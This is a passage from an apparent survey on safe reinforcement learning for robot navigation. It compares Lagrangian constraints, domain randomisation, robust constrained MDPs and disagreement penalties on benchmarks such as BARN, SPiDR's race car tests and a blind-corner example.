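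The hardest assumption to meet in navigation is that the robot can always get from any state to any other. A robot that has fallen down a staircase cannot drive back up and try a different route. Chen and colleagues consider the assumption natural for many robot tasks, such as moving an arm, but they show that without it the shortfall can grow in proportion to the length of the run, as it would for the worst possible policy.

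Even when all the assumptions hold, the guarantee covers total reward, not collisions. Over 10,000 steps, a shortfall of 100 points is 1% of the largest possible reward. If the penalty is 4 points per collision, 25 collisions could account for that shortfall.

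## The methods tested on the same robot and courses

The experiments described so far used different robots, simulators and rewards, so comparing their collision rates means little. The Jackal benchmark by Xu and colleagues, the source of the opening example, tests a collision penalty, a Lagrangian method and varied training courses on one robot. It also tests policies with memory and two planners that don't use learning.

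### What the benchmark compared

The baseline policy is a neural network that takes only the current lidar scan and the goal's position as input. It trains on 50 courses with fixed obstacles, using the reward from the opening example, which includes a 4-point collision penalty. Xu and colleagues chose the reward's values by trying many combinations. Training failed without the progress term. The robot could learn without the collision penalty, but a moderate penalty sped up training and improved the final policy.

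In an earlier draft, Xu and colleagues explain that they searched for a good value of the multiplier λ for the Lagrangian version, then held it fixed during training. The draft and the published version give identical results for this method, so the published result almost certainly used a fixed λ too. A fixed λ amounts to a collision penalty, so the benchmark probably compares two penalties rather than testing a multiplier that adjusts to the cost.

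To test domain randomisation, Xu and colleagues trained the baseline on 5, 10, 50, 100 or 250 courses. Only the obstacle layout varied between courses, so the test covers just one of the four kinds of model error. Another policy learned a model of the robot's motion and used it to plan ahead.

The main classical planner is the *dynamic window approach* (DWA). It takes many combinations of forward and turning speed that the robot could reach in the next moment, predicts where each would lead, and picks the best one that avoids obstacles. The other classical planner, *timed elastic band* (TEB), repeatedly adjusts a whole planned path and its timing.

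Xu and colleagues held back 50 courses of each type (fixed obstacles, moving boxes and moving walls) for testing. Each simulated result for a learned policy is an average over three training runs.

### Results in simulation

The table shows results on the 50 unseen courses with fixed obstacles. The last column is calculated from the other figures, as explained below.

| Method | Success | Average successful run | Average failed run | Implied collision rate |
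|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 65% | 7.5 s | 8.0 s | 32–35% |
| Lagrangian | 74% | 8.6 s | 16.2 s | 21–26% |
| Planning with a learned model | 70% | 24.7 s | 55.7 s | 9–30% |
| DWA | 82% | 35.6 s | 62.7 s | 4–18% |
| TEB | 70% | 26.9 s | 26.9 s | 20–30% |

DWA succeeded most often but took nearly five times as long as the baseline. The baseline and the Lagrangian policy both succeeded on about 80% of their training courses, so the Lagrangian policy's advantage appeared only on unfamiliar ones. Xu and colleagues suggest that the safety constraint kept the policy from overfitting to its training courses.

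Training on more courses had a similar effect. The baseline's success rate on unseen courses was 43% after training on 5 courses, 54% after 10, 65% after 50, 72% after 100 and 74% after 250. The last increase is smaller than the variation between training runs, so 100 courses gave most of the benefit. No policy was trained with the Lagrangian method on 250 courses.

Even on their training courses, these policies failed about one run in five, although Xu and colleagues had checked that each course was solvable on its own. Simulator error cannot explain those failures, because training and testing used the same simulator.

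### Collisions and timeouts

A run fails if the robot collides or takes more than 80 seconds, and the success rate does not distinguish collisions from timeouts. Xu and colleagues therefore measure safety by *survival time*, the average length of a failed run. A robot that gets stuck lasts the full 80 seconds, whereas one that crashes usually fails sooner. The measure is indirect, since a slow robot also takes longer to reach the obstacle it hits.

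Survival time puts bounds on the collision rate. If a fraction f of the failed runs were timeouts, those runs alone would add 80f seconds to the average survival time, so f can be at most that average divided by 80. For the baseline this limit is 10%, so at least 90% of its failures were collisions, and it collided in about 32% to 35% of all runs.

By the same calculation, the Lagrangian policy collided less often than the baseline, and DWA collided less often than either. The range for the policy with a learned model is too wide to rank it. TEB collided in at least 20% of runs, so classical planners are not always safe.

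The benchmark's text gives DWA a survival time of 88.6 seconds, but its table gives 62.7. The table is more likely to be right, because 88.6 seconds exceeds the time limit and matches the earlier draft, in which DWA succeeded on only 43% of courses.

### Policies with memory

Xu and colleagues also trained networks that receive the last four or eight observations. The table gives success rates for the baseline network and two kinds of network designed for sequences, a gated recurrent unit (GRU) and a transformer.

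| Network | Fixed obstacles | Moving boxes | Moving walls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current observation only | 65% | 50% | 67% |
| GRU, four observations | 51% | 48% | 82% |
| Transformer, four observations | 68% | 52% | 33% |
| Transformer, eight observations | 46% | 44% | 15% |

Memory helped most where the robot had to judge motion in advance. The robot can pass between the moving walls only while they are moving apart, and a single scan does not show which way they are moving. Among the boxes, the policy without memory did about as well by dodging whatever came close.

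A longer memory can also make learning harder. With fixed obstacles, every type of network did worse with eight observations than with four. With moving walls, the transformer's results had a standard deviation of 28 percentage points across training runs, so its low average partly reflects unreliable training.

### Results on the real robot

Xu and colleagues then ran six systems on a real Jackal in three places without moving obstacles: a course like those in the benchmark, a cramped indoor space and a 30-metre route. Each system had three attempts in each place.

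| System | Benchmark-like course | Cramped indoor space | 30-metre route | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline, 50 courses | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 of 9 |
| Lagrangian, 50 courses | 3 | 2 | 1 | 6 of 9 |
| Planning with a learned model | 3 | 3 | 0 | 6 of 9 |
| Transformer, four observations | 3 | 2 | 2 | 7 of 9 |
| DWA | 3 | 2 | 3 | 8 of 9 |
| Baseline, 250 courses | 3 | 3 | 3 | 9 of 9 |

The policy trained on 250 courses was also much faster than DWA, covering the long route in 22.6 seconds compared with DWA's 66.9. The transformer had beaten the baseline by only three percentage points in simulation, but it completed seven real runs while the baseline completed two. Xu and colleagues suggest that past observations matter more in the real world because it is less predictable than a simulator.

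The evidence for training on more courses is fairly strong. If the two baseline policies were equally reliable, a gap as wide as 2 against 9 would arise by chance only about 0.2% of the time. The same calculation for the baseline and the Lagrangian policy gives about 15%. Both calculations treat the runs as independent, which probably overstates the evidence because each system repeats the same course three times. Xu and colleagues also tested only one trained network per method, so chance variation in training could explain some of the differences.

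The totals do not show that any of the systems is safe, because a policy that fails in one run out of five would still complete nine in a row about 13% of the time. The totals also do not distinguish a crash from a robot that got stuck.

### The BARN Challenge

The benchmark's fixed-obstacle courses come from a public collection called BARN (Benchmark Autonomous Robot Navigation). Since 2022, an annual competition has used the same courses and the same type of robot. Teams qualify in simulation, then drive a real Jackal through three courses of cardboard boxes with a few centimetres of clearance. Each team gets five timed runs per course, and only its best three count.

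The table shows the best finals results from the BARN Challenge leaderboard. The courses change every year, so only results from the same year are comparable.

| Year | Best classical system | Best learned system |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 8 of 9 | 2 of 9 |
| 2023 | 9 of 9 | 6 of 9 |
| 2024 | 5 of 9 | 6 of 9 |
| 2025 | 7 of 9 | none competed |
| 2026 | 7 of 9 | none competed |

*Autonomous Ground Navigation in Highly Constrained Spaces* (Xiao, Xu et al., 2022) reports that a policy trained by reinforcement learning won the simulated round of the 2022 competition but came last in the finals. The team from Temple University had trained it on a TurtleBot2, which is smaller than the Jackal. Most of its crashes were light grazes along the side, as one would expect from a policy that had learned to steer a narrower robot. The classical systems also needed changes to work on the real courses. None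 of the three finalists could complete a single real run with the software they had submitted, so the organisers gave them time to adjust it on site.

The more successful learned systems relied on hand-written safety checks. According to Xiao and colleagues' report on the 2023 competition, the runner-up combined a learned policy with a program that predicted collisions and backed the robot away. The organisers ran Temple's entry without adjustment because the team could not attend, and it failed every run. The 2024 report by Xiao and colleagues describes the only win for a learned policy. The policy was trained to imitate the classical system that won in 2023, and a separate check slowed, turned or reversed the robot when a collision looked imminent. The robot completed all ten runs on the first two courses and none of the five on the hardest.

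No policy trained by reinforcement learning has won the finals. One might have competed in 2025, but its team member fell ill, according to Xiao and colleagues' report on that year. In their 2026 report, Xiao and colleagues attribute the repeated wins by classical systems to robustness, explainability and how easy such systems are to check, debug and adjust.

However, classical systems have not solved the problem. Counting only the best runs leaves out many failures. The 2026 winner completed only 7 of its 18 runs. Each team also had to make one attempt per course before adjusting its software, and only one of these 12 attempts succeeded. Wireless interference also disrupted the finals and cut off the runner-up for most of its session on the third course.

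Scoring in the simulated round heavily rewards speed. A run that reaches the goal without a collision scores the ideal time divided by the actual time, with a maximum of 0.5 and a minimum of 0.125. All other runs score zero. The ideal time is the time the route would take at top speed, which is 5 seconds for a 10-metre route at 2 metres per second. Using the averages in Xu and colleagues' table, the formula gives about 0.33 for the baseline and 0.12 for DWA, although the baseline collided far more often.

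### Newer comparisons

More recent work often reports collisions separately. *EIDA* tested learned and classical systems on 100 BARN courses in Gazebo, the benchmark's simulator. All the systems below received a route from a conventional path planner. E-Band is a classical planner that bends a path away from obstacles.

| System | Success | Collisions | Timeouts |
|---|---|---|---|
| DWA | 46.0% | 37.0% | 17.0% |
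| E-Band | 57.7% | 9.7% | 32.6% |
| Learned policy, standard motion model | 80.8% | 18.4% | 0.8% |
| Learned policy, fitted motion model (EIDA) | 89.3% | 9.2% | 1.4% |

The standard learned policy succeeded far more often than E-Band but also collided almost twice as often, which success rates alone would not show.

Both learned policies were trained in a fast, simple simulator introduced in *FlashNav* (Wang, Qian and colleagues, 2026). *FlashNav* reports that policies with a 10-point collision penalty reached 100% success in training within 17 to 33 seconds on average. EIDA's standard policy still failed in about a fifth of its runs in Gazebo, so perfect success in training did not carry over even to another simulator.

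EIDA reduces the model error itself by fitting the simulated motion and speed readings to recordings of the target robot. For a real Unitree Go2, it used about 44 minutes of training recordings. The resulting policy reached the goal without a collision in all 20 trials with fixed obstacles, compared with 4 of 20 for the standard policy. EIDA's policy also received a short history of speed readings, so the fitted model may not explain all of the improvement.

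Learned policies can differ in safety even when their success rates are close. *CeDR-Nav* (2026) reports 86.3% success and 3.0% collisions for its own policy across all 300 BARN courses, compared with 84.0% success and 6.7% collisions for an earlier policy, DRL-DCLP.

Results for the classical planner DWA also vary widely, with success rates of 46%, 55% and 82% in different papers, presumably because the settings and choice of courses differ. The 55% comes from *Beyond Visibility Limits* (2025), which tested DWA on BARN courses at 0.5 metres per second. DWA collided in 9% of runs, while the proposed learned policy succeeded in 94% and collided in 3%. Papers that propose a learned policy tend to report that it beats DWA, whereas classical systems have won four of the five BARN finals, where each team adjusts its own software. Some of the difference may come from how much effort went into tuning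 the classical planner.

A learned component can also do that tuning. *Adaptive Dynamics Planning for Robot Navigation* (2025) uses one to adjust the motion model inside a classical planner. On 50 of the hardest BARN courses, this raised one planner's success rate from 50.7% to 80.3%, but another's only from 2.7% to 8.5%.

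## Constraints that allow for simulator error

The cost limits described so far apply to one simulator or to an average over many. A robot can meet either kind of limit in training and still exceed it in the building where it works. Several methods therefore account for the simulator's possible errors in the limit.

### A limit for every possible environment

The strictest version is the *robust CMDP*. The designer first chooses an *uncertainty set* U, a collection of environments that might turn out to be the real one. The policy must then satisfy

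C(π, P) ≤ d for every environment P in U,

where C(π, P) is the expected total cost of policy π in environment P. Among the policies that meet this requirement, the best is the one whose worst-case reward across the set is highest. If the set contains only one environment, the problem is an ordinary CMDP.

The earlier robot has to stop for a box half a metre ahead, on a floor with a friction coefficient between 0.3 and 0.8. A 5% limit on the average collision risk let it drive at 1.79 metres per second. If the 5% limit applies to each floor separately, a robot with one fixed speed has to be able to stop on all of them, which lowers its top speed only slightly, to 1.72 metres per second.

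The protection covers only the friction coefficients in the set. The slower robot still hits the box on the wet floor, where the coefficient is 0.25. Extending the set down to 0.1 would lower the robot's top speed to 0.99 metres per second, even on dry floors.

Much of the theory assumes that the uncertainty set is *rectangular*: each state and action has its own range of possible next-state distributions, and the worst case can combine any choice from one range with any choice from another. The assumption simplifies the mathematics but allows implausible worst cases. For example, a robot's steering may pull slightly to the left or to the right. A real robot would pull the same way all day, and a policy with memory could learn to correct for it. With a rectangular set, the policy must also be safe if the steering pulls left beside every left-hand wall and right beside every right-hand wall.

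### Why the robust problem is hard to solve

The worst environment for cost may not be the worst for reward. A slippery floor might cause the most collisions, while a thick carpet slows the robot the most.

Lagrangian training works in an ordinary CMDP because the reward minus λ times the cost is itself a reward in the same simulator, so any standard algorithm can maximise it. The robust version undermines this approach because the worst-case reward comes from the carpet and the worst-case cost from the slippery floor, and no single simulator produces both.

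*Near-Optimal Policy Identification in Robust Constrained Markov Decision Processes via Epigraph Form* (Kitamura, Kozuno and colleagues, 2024) proves that training can get stuck as a result, even with only two environments. In its example, the change that would improve the objective in one environment raises the cost in the other by a matching amount. The two gradients cancel, so training stops, although a very different policy would have a better combined score. The gap between the two scores is at least 3γ/16 of the largest possible total cost, where γ is the discount factor, or about 17% when γ is 0.9.

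Their alternative sets a target for the objective, measures how far the policy misses the target and how far it exceeds each cost limit, and reduces whichever is largest instead of adding the objective and costs together. The algorithm makes the target harder if the policy can meet it and all the limits, and easier if not. In small, randomly generated problems with five constraints, it quickly found policies that met the limits, while Lagrangian methods sometimes failed to.

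Kitamura and colleagues also presented a proof that their algorithm always finds a near-optimal policy. They have since published a correction, because one step of the proof is false in general and the main guarantee fails with it. A repair is unlikely, because *Revisiting Subgradient Dominance in Robust MDPs* (2026) proves that finding a near-optimal policy for a robust CMDP is NP-hard, even for a finite rectangular set, and so is deciding whether any policy meets the limits. Unless P = NP, no efficient algorithm can solve every such problem, though a method may still work well on a particular robot.

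Sun, He and colleagues (2024), in *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Under Model Mismatch*, aim for a weaker guarantee, which covers each training update rather than the final policy. Their method extends constrained policy optimisation (CPO) to an uncertainty set:

1. Find the environment in the set where the current policy earns the least reward.
2. Improve the policy's reward in that environment, while keeping the new policy close to the current one.
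3. Move the result to a nearby policy that meets the cost limit in the worst environment for cost.

The last step is needed because CPO can reach a point where no nearby policy meets the limit. The proof is difficult because every new policy has its own worst environments, which cannot be identified until the policy has been chosen. Sun and colleagues use the current policy's worst environments instead, and prove that this still bounds the change in worst-case reward and the excess over the cost limit at each update. As with CPO, the policy can still exceed the limit within that bound. The algorithm also has to find the worst environment. It can do this accurately when there are few states, but for larger problems it has to train an approximate model of that environment.

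*Rectified Robust Policy Optimization for Model-Uncertain Constrained Reinforcement Learning without Strong Duality* (2025) proposes another method, which does not need the Lagrangian version to have the same solution as the original problem. The paper describes the area as relatively underexplored.

### Giving more weight to bad models

A robust CMDP treats an unlikely environment in the set the same as a likely one. *Risk-Averse Model Uncertainty for Distributionally Robust Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Queeney and Benosman, 2023) assigns probabilities to the possible models and gives extra weight to those with worse outcomes.

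Each time the training algorithm estimates the future cost of an action, it considers five slightly different outcomes. It sorts the five predicted costs from highest to lowest and takes a weighted average. In the main experiments the weights are about 46%, 23%, 15%, 10% and 6%, compared with 20% each in an ordinary average. The CVaR limit in VIA, described earlier, also emphasises bad outcomes, but from the worst runs in one simulator rather than from the worst models.

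The five outcomes all come from a single simulator. The algorithm takes the simulated change in the state and multiplies each part of it by a random factor between 0.8 and 1.2. If the simulator moves the robot 10 centimetres, each outcome moves it between 8 and 12. The designer therefore doesn't need an adjustable simulator or a guess about which physical parameter is wrong. But this method cannot add a missing obstacle, and anything that stays constant in the simulator stays constant in all five outcomes.

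Queeney and Benosman prove that their weighted limit is equivalent to a robust one. The policy must meet the ordinary limit on average across the models, even under the worst reweighting of their probabilities that the chosen weights allow. Reweighting can make an unlikely model more likely, but a model the designer left out still has a probability of zero.

They tested the method on five simulated control tasks, such as balancing a pole and walking on four legs. They trained five policies for each method on each task, then ran them in test environments with altered physics. The table gives rewards and costs relative to standard constrained training.

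| Training | Met the cost limit | Reward | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard constrained training | 51% | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Domain randomisation, wrong parameter | 55% | 1.02 | 1.02 |
| Five outcomes, equal weights | 74% | 1.05 | 0.67 |
| Domain randomisation, right parameter | 76% | 1.14 | 0.72 |
| Five outcomes, more weight on the worst | 80% | 1.08 | 0.51 |
| Adversary that sometimes picks harmful actions | 82% | 1.05 | 0.48 |

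Randomising a parameter other than the one that changed in the tests helped very little. The version that randomised the right parameter was trained on a subset of the test environments, an advantage that no designer of a real robot has.

Most of the benefit of Queeney and Benosman's method came from varying the outcomes, which raised the share of policies that met the limit from 51% to 74%. Giving extra weight to the worst outcomes added another six percentage points. A fifth of the test results still exceeded the limit, and none of the tasks involved navigation or a real robot.

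### Disagreement as a warning

Another approach compares the predictions of several models and makes the robot more careful where they disagree. Kahn, Villaflor and colleagues developed an early version for robots that learn from gentle crashes in the real world (*Uncertainty-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Collision Avoidance*, 2017).

They trained several neural networks to predict, from a camera image, whether a planned series of commands would lead to a collision. Each network learned from a different random sample of the robot's experience, so the networks tended to agree in familiar situations and disagree in unfamiliar ones. Each one outputs a score, and the estimated risk is

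logistic(mean score + w × standard deviation of the scores),

where the logistic function converts a score into a probability and w sets how cautious the robot is. A mean score of −3 corresponds to a risk of 4.7%. If the scores have a standard deviation of 2 and w is 1, the estimate rises to 27%. The planner multiplies this risk by the square of the robot's speed, so in unfamiliar surroundings slow movement scores better.

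With this method, a real drone learning to fly around a single obstacle crashed far less often during training, especially at high speed, but took longer to approach its target speed. A model car had 13% fewer crashes above 0.6 metres per second. By the end of training, it completed almost 70% of its runs without a collision, whether or not it took disagreement into account. The car results combine only two training runs per version.

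Kahn and colleagues tested a simulated drone with the networks' disagreement replaced by a constant. Small constants did not make training safer, and a large one made the drone far too slow. The disagreement therefore seems to have contained information about the surroundings, in addition to slowing the drone in general. Kahn and colleagues warn that the robot can still crash badly if the networks are too confident.

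### From simulated cost to real cost

SPiDR, by As and colleagues, applies the same idea to randomised simulators. It measures how much their predictions of the robot's next state differ, rather than their predictions of collisions.

It starts from a bound on the real cost:

real cost ≤ average simulated cost + γL/(1 − γ) × average model error.

The averages are over the randomised simulators, and the model error counts only in the states the policy visits in those simulators. L is the most the expected future cost can change per unit change in the state. The model error is the *Wasserstein distance* between the simulated and real distributions of the next state, which is the average distance probability has to move to turn one distribution into the other. Unlike total variation distance, it stays small when the simulated and real positions are only slightly apart.

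Suppose the discount factor is 0.99, the simulators misplace the robot by a millimetre per step, and a 10-centimetre change in position can change the future cost by at most 1. Then L is 10 per metre, and the real cost can exceed the simulated cost by at most 99 × 10 × 0.001 = 0.99.

A policy would be safe if its simulated cost plus the error term stayed within the limit. The designer cannot calculate the error term without data from the real robot, so SPiDR estimates it from disagreement. Training works as follows:

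1. Draw random settings for each of many simulated robots, as in ordinary domain randomisation.
2. Let the policy choose an action and carry it out under the robot's own settings.
3. Simulate the same action from the same state under n other random settings, and add up the variances of the predicted next state's components.
4. Add w times this total to the cost of the step, where w is a fixed weight.
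5. Train the policy on the altered costs with any CMDP algorithm, keeping the original limit.

In the braking example, a robot that rolls straight at a constant speed reaches nearly the same place on every floor, so the extra cost is close to zero. If it brakes hard or turns sharply, the predictions spread out. The policy can avoid this extra cost by slowing down earlier.

Lowering the cost limit during training is a simpler way to be cautious, but it adds the same margin everywhere. As and colleagues tried training limits of 7.5 and zero on a real model race car, and the car exceeded its intended limit with both. With the limit of zero, the training algorithm never found a policy that met it, even in simulation.

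In three simulated tasks, simulating eight extra settings was enough to satisfy the constraint, and simulating up to 32 made training only slightly longer.

### What SPiDR guarantees

The main theorem covers an idealised version of the method. If the extra cost at every step is at least γL/(1 − γ) times the largest model error of any of the simulators, a policy that meets the limit in simulation with these extra costs also meets the original limit in the real environment. This follows directly from the bound, but nobody can calculate the extra cost that the theorem requires.

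A second theorem connects that cost to disagreement. With high probability, the largest model error is at most

C₁ × disagreement + C₂ × ε + terms that shrink as n grows.

Here ε is a limit on the KL divergence between the real next-state distribution and the simulators' combined distribution, and the same limit applies to each simulator. The ε term does not shrink, however many simulators agree.

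Among other conditions on the simulators and the task, these theorems require the KL divergence to be finite. They don't apply to the loose cable, because the simulators assign zero probability to a wheel catching on it, which makes the divergence infinite.

The simulators' predictions also have to differ by some minimum amount everywhere. As and colleagues acknowledge that if the predictions collapse to a single point, the variance "trivially underestimates any model mismatch." Increasing the weight on the variance does not help in that case, because the variance is zero.

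The guarantee requires the expected future cost to change gradually with the state, but a collision cost jumps from 0 to 1 at contact. It also requires that some policy can meet the limit with the extra costs included, which may be impossible if the weight is large. Even when these conditions hold, the guarantee covers only the expected cost.

Since the constants are unknown, the designer has to choose the weight w by experiment. As and colleagues recommend starting on the real robot with the largest value in a plausible range, then lowering it until the real cost is close to the limit. If the initial weight is large enough, the first run is already safe and later runs only improve performance, but the designer cannot confirm beforehand that it is large enough.

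### The race car and the quadruped

With a suitable weight, SPiDR met the cost limit on both real robots that As and colleagues tested, the race car and the four-legged Unitree Go1. Ordinary domain randomisation met it only in simulation. The Go1 result also held when they switched to a different learning algorithm.

The car's task was to reach a goal without hitting obstacles or leaving its area. The cost of a collision was the car's kinetic energy, so a fast crash counted more than a light touch. This is close to a navigation task, but the car did not have to detect anything, because a motion-capture system supplied its exact position and the goal and obstacles never moved. The main source of error was the car's dynamics, and disagreement about the next state measures this kind of error best.

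In the Go1 test, the robot had to follow commands for speed and direction, with no obstacles to avoid. It incurred a cost of 1 at each step in which any joint was in the outer part of its range. With SPiDR, the robot completed every trial without a fall and followed the commands about as well as it did with ordinary domain randomisation. With Queeney and Benosman's method at its default settings, it followed them in only 12% of trials and fell in the rest. The comparison put their method at a disadvantage, because it trained in a single simulator without domain randomisation. As and colleagues suggest that combining the two might work better.

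These are good results for safety under inaccurate physics, but each policy had only five or ten trials. The best results also partly reflect tuning, because As and colleagues compared several weights on the real robots.

### Errors that all the simulators share

Disagreement between simulators cannot reveal an error they all share. If every simulator models a table as a solid box, they all predict the same motion beneath it and SPiDR adds no cost there. Disagreement also does not always indicate an error. In the earlier two-door example, all the simulators give the same wrong probabilities, but their predictions still vary by chance. If the two halls are one unit apart, the variance of the predicted hall is 0.24 for the risky door and 0.25 for the safe one, so SPiDR would add slightly more cost to the safe door.

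Even so, SPiDR coped with some shared errors in As and colleagues' simulated tests. In one navigation task, a simulated robot had to reach goals while avoiding vases and hazard zones. The training simulators varied only its motor strength, but the test environments also changed its mass and damping. In a simulated version of the race car task, the test environment included tyre forces, which all the training simulators left out. SPiDR met the cost limit in both tasks and in four others, while ordinary domain randomisation exceeded it in all six. Widening the randomised throttle range for the simulated race car from 0.4–0.6 to 0.1–0.9 did not make ordinary domain randomisation safe either.

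This is probably because different errors often affect the same manoeuvres. Fast driving makes the simulators disagree about the effect of the throttle, and it also makes tyres slip. A penalty on the disagreement therefore discourages the driving that the missing tyre forces make dangerous. Such a lucky overlap is plausible for errors in the dynamics, but much less likely for a cable or a glass door, which a robot can hit while driving slowly and predictably.

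### A test where the penalty increased collisions

*Learning from World Feedback* (Wang, 2026) reports a navigation test in which penalising disagreement made collisions more common. A simulated robot with a 32-beam lidar crossed a 10-by-10-metre arena with eight fixed obstacles and four moving ones. A planner, rather than a trained policy, chose its actions. The planner compared 50 sequences of ten actions, used a learned model of the robot's motion to predict where each would lead, and carried out the first action of the best one.

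The planner's score combined the remaining distance to the goal, a small penalty for effort and a weighted risk signal. Wang tried four signals:

- disagreement between learned models about the next state
- the output of a neural network trained on past episodes to predict collisions
- the shortest lidar distance along the planned path
- the time until that distance would fall below 40 centimetres

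The table shows the share of 200 episodes that ended in a collision.

| Weight of the risk signal | Disagreement | Collision predictor | Lidar distance | Time to collision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 26% | 26% | 26% | 26% |
| 1 | 30% | 16% | 4% | 12% |
| 5 | 34% | 14% | 1% | 11% |

The increase from 26% to 34% is only moderately strong evidence of harm. If the two sets of episodes were independent, a difference at least that large would arise by chance about 8% of the time. Wang used the same starting positions and obstacles for each signal, which should make the comparison more precise, but gives no significance test for this difference. The evidence that penalising disagreement did not help is much stronger.

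Wang attributes the failure to where the models disagreed. Across about 50,000 states, the correlation between disagreement and closeness to an obstacle was only 0.11. Near moving obstacles it was −0.06, because the models could predict the motion well once the obstacle was in view. The models disagreed more in open areas with little training data, so penalising disagreement steered the planner away from open space and towards predictable but narrow gaps.

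More accurate models did not reliably make the robot safer. Without a risk signal, the collision rate ranged from 12% to 38% across four types of model, and the type with the second-lowest prediction error had the most collisions.

The lidar signal separated collisions from safe states perfectly, but this is less impressive than it looks because the signal was almost the definition of a collision. The planner calculated the lidar distance from a map of the obstacles' current positions, and a collision meant coming within 5 centimetres of an obstacle. A robot with a real lidar has no map of what lies behind the nearest obstacle. The collision predictor's result is harder to explain, because its inputs were only the robot's own position, motion and action, and the obstacles were in new random places in every episode.

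### Why the results differ

Wang's result is consistent with SPiDR's because the two methods use disagreement differently. Wang's planner used disagreement in place of a collision penalty, so nothing prevented the robot from accepting a higher risk of collision in exchange for more predictable motion. SPiDR adds disagreement to an existing safety cost. The added amount is never negative, so a policy that keeps the total within the limit also keeps the original cost within it in simulation.

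The models also disagree for different reasons. SPiDR's simulators have different physical settings, so they disagree where the outcome depends on those settings. Wang's models learned from the same 200 episodes and differed only through randomness in training or prediction, so their disagreement mostly reflected gaps in the data. Wang limits the conclusion to partially observed tasks with sharp boundaries between safe and unsafe states, and expects disagreement to work better where the robot observes everything and the dynamics are smooth. SPiDR's race car observed everything. The one test with partial observation by As and colleagues was a simulated pole-balancing task with camera images. SPiDR stayed within its safety limit in that task by using the simulator's hidden state to calculate disagreement during training.

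Disagreement between networks did help Kahn's drone and car, which worked from camera images alone. But those networks predicted whether the robot would collide, and uncertainty about a collision is much more closely related to danger than uncertainty about the next state.

Wang recommends testing any risk signal against recorded outcomes before using it, and rejecting it if the correlation is below 0.3. Disagreement would have failed this test. A more suitable test for SPiDR would be whether the extra cost covers the difference between simulated and real cost. When As and colleagues checked this between training and test simulators, the extra cost covered the difference in all six tasks, though with almost no margin for a walking humanoid. The same check on a real robot would need runs in which the robot came close to obstacles, which a careful operator tries to avoid.

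## Why partial observation breaks the guarantees

SPiDR's race car could observe everything relevant to its task, but a robot in a hospital has to drive without knowing what is behind the next corner. Its policy can respond only to what the robot has observed, so it treats two situations the same if they have looked the same so far, even if only one is safe. This limits what training can guarantee even when the simulator is exact.

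### A robot at a blind corner

Suppose a robot approaches a corner in a narrow corridor and can see only 1 metre of floor ahead. It takes 0.2 seconds to react and then brakes at 2 metres per second squared. From a speed of v metres per second, it travels 0.2v metres before it starts to brake and v²/4 metres while braking. To stop for a box just out of sight, it needs

0.2v + v²/4 ≤ 1,

which allows a speed of up to 1.64 metres per second.

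Now replace the box with a person walking towards the robot at 1.5 metres per second. The robot needs 0.2 + v/2 seconds to stop, and in that time the person walks 0.3 + 0.75v metres. The robot comes to rest before they meet only if

0.3 + 0.95v + v²/4 ≤ 1,

so its speed can be at most 0.63 metres per second. At 1.6 metres per second, it would still be moving at 1.3 when it hit the person.

The robot sees the same empty floor in both cases, and when nothing is around the corner. It has to choose its speed before it can tell which case it is in.

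### How often the simulator puts someone there

Suppose the robot drives the last 3 metres before the corner at either 1.6 or 0.6 metres per second. The slower approach takes 3.1 seconds longer. The robot loses 1 point per second and 100 points per collision. At the higher speed, it hits anyone who is coming. Ignoring discounting, the higher speed scores better if someone comes on fewer than 3.1% of simulated passes.

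The table compares this penalty with a cost limit that allows a collision on at most 3% of passes.

| Simulated passes with someone coming | Trained with the penalty | Trained with the limit |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | Always fast | Always fast |
| 5% | Always slow | Fast on 60% of passes |
| 20% | Always slow | Fast on 15% of passes |

If the robot could see around the corner, it would slow down when someone was coming and drive fast otherwise, however often people came. Because it cannot, the expected penalty depends on how often each hidden situation occurs in the simulator, and the collision limit applies only to the average over those situations. If someone comes on 2% of passes in the simulator but 20% in the real building, both methods produce a robot that collides on 20% of real passes. Even if the simulator is accurate and the frequency is 2% in both places, the robot stays within its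 limit while hitting everyone who comes around the corner.

Domain randomisation has the same weakness. If the designer draws a frequency between 0 and 4% for each episode, and the robot cannot tell which value applies, the average is 2%, so the robot always drives fast. A robust limit over the same range would still allow the higher speed on 75% of passes. It would make the robot slow down almost every time only if the uncertainty set included a building where someone is always coming.

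Randomisation also covers only the hidden situations that the designer included. If simulated people never move faster than 1.5 m/s, a robot that has learned to approach the corner at 0.6 m/s will still be moving when a runner comes around it at 3 m/s.

One remedy is to penalise risk as well as collisions. Kamran, Fernandez Lopez and colleagues (2020), in *Risk-Aware High-level Decisions for Automated Driving at Occluded Intersections with Reinforcement Learning*, trained a car to cross junctions where it could not see all the traffic. Penalising risky situations led to safer actions than penalising only collisions, and the car was less overcautious than one following hand-written rules. A risk penalty can apply even when no other car is coming, so it can depend less on how often other cars appear.

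A penalty for being close to visible obstacles helps less here, because the person is not yet visible. *Beyond Visibility Limits* reports that distance-based rewards frequently lead to collisions when visibility is restricted. Its proposed reward also accounts for how quickly the lidar readings change.

### Beliefs and memory

A robot can do better if its earlier observations contain clues. A belief combines these clues into a probability for each hidden state. Karkus, Hsu and Lee (2018), in *Integrating Algorithmic Planning and Deep Learning for Partially Observable Navigation*, build the standard two-step update into a neural network:

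1. Predict the new state: b′(s) = Σ T(s′, a, s) × b(s′), summed over all previous states s′.
2. Correct the prediction with the new observation: b(s) = η × Z(s, o) × b′(s).

T is the probability of moving from s′ to s after action a, Z is the probability of observation o in state s, and η scales the results so that they add up to 1.

Suppose the robot at the corner has a microphone that detects footsteps on 80% of the passes when someone is coming and gives a false alarm on 5% of the others. If someone comes on 2% of passes, the correction step raises the probability that someone is coming to 25% when the microphone detects footsteps and lowers it to 0.4% when it doesn't. A robot trained with the 100-point penalty would now slow down only when it detected footsteps, and would collide on 0.4% of all passes instead of 2%.

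The belief also depends on the simulator. If someone comes on 20% of passes in the real building, the correct probability after silence is 5%, which is high enough that the robot should slow down. But a policy trained with the 2% figure acts as if the probability were 0.4%, so it drives fast and collides on 4% of passes.

A policy can use a neural network with memory, such as a recurrent network, instead of calculating a belief. The network may learn to keep the useful parts of the history. Kulkarni and Alexis (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning for Collision-free Flight Exploiting Deep Collision Encoding*, model drone navigation as a POMDP and use a recurrent network. They randomise the camera's position, sensor delays and noise, and the drone's response to commands. They also restrict the drone to flying in directions its camera can see, which prevents it from drifting sideways into something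 outside the image.

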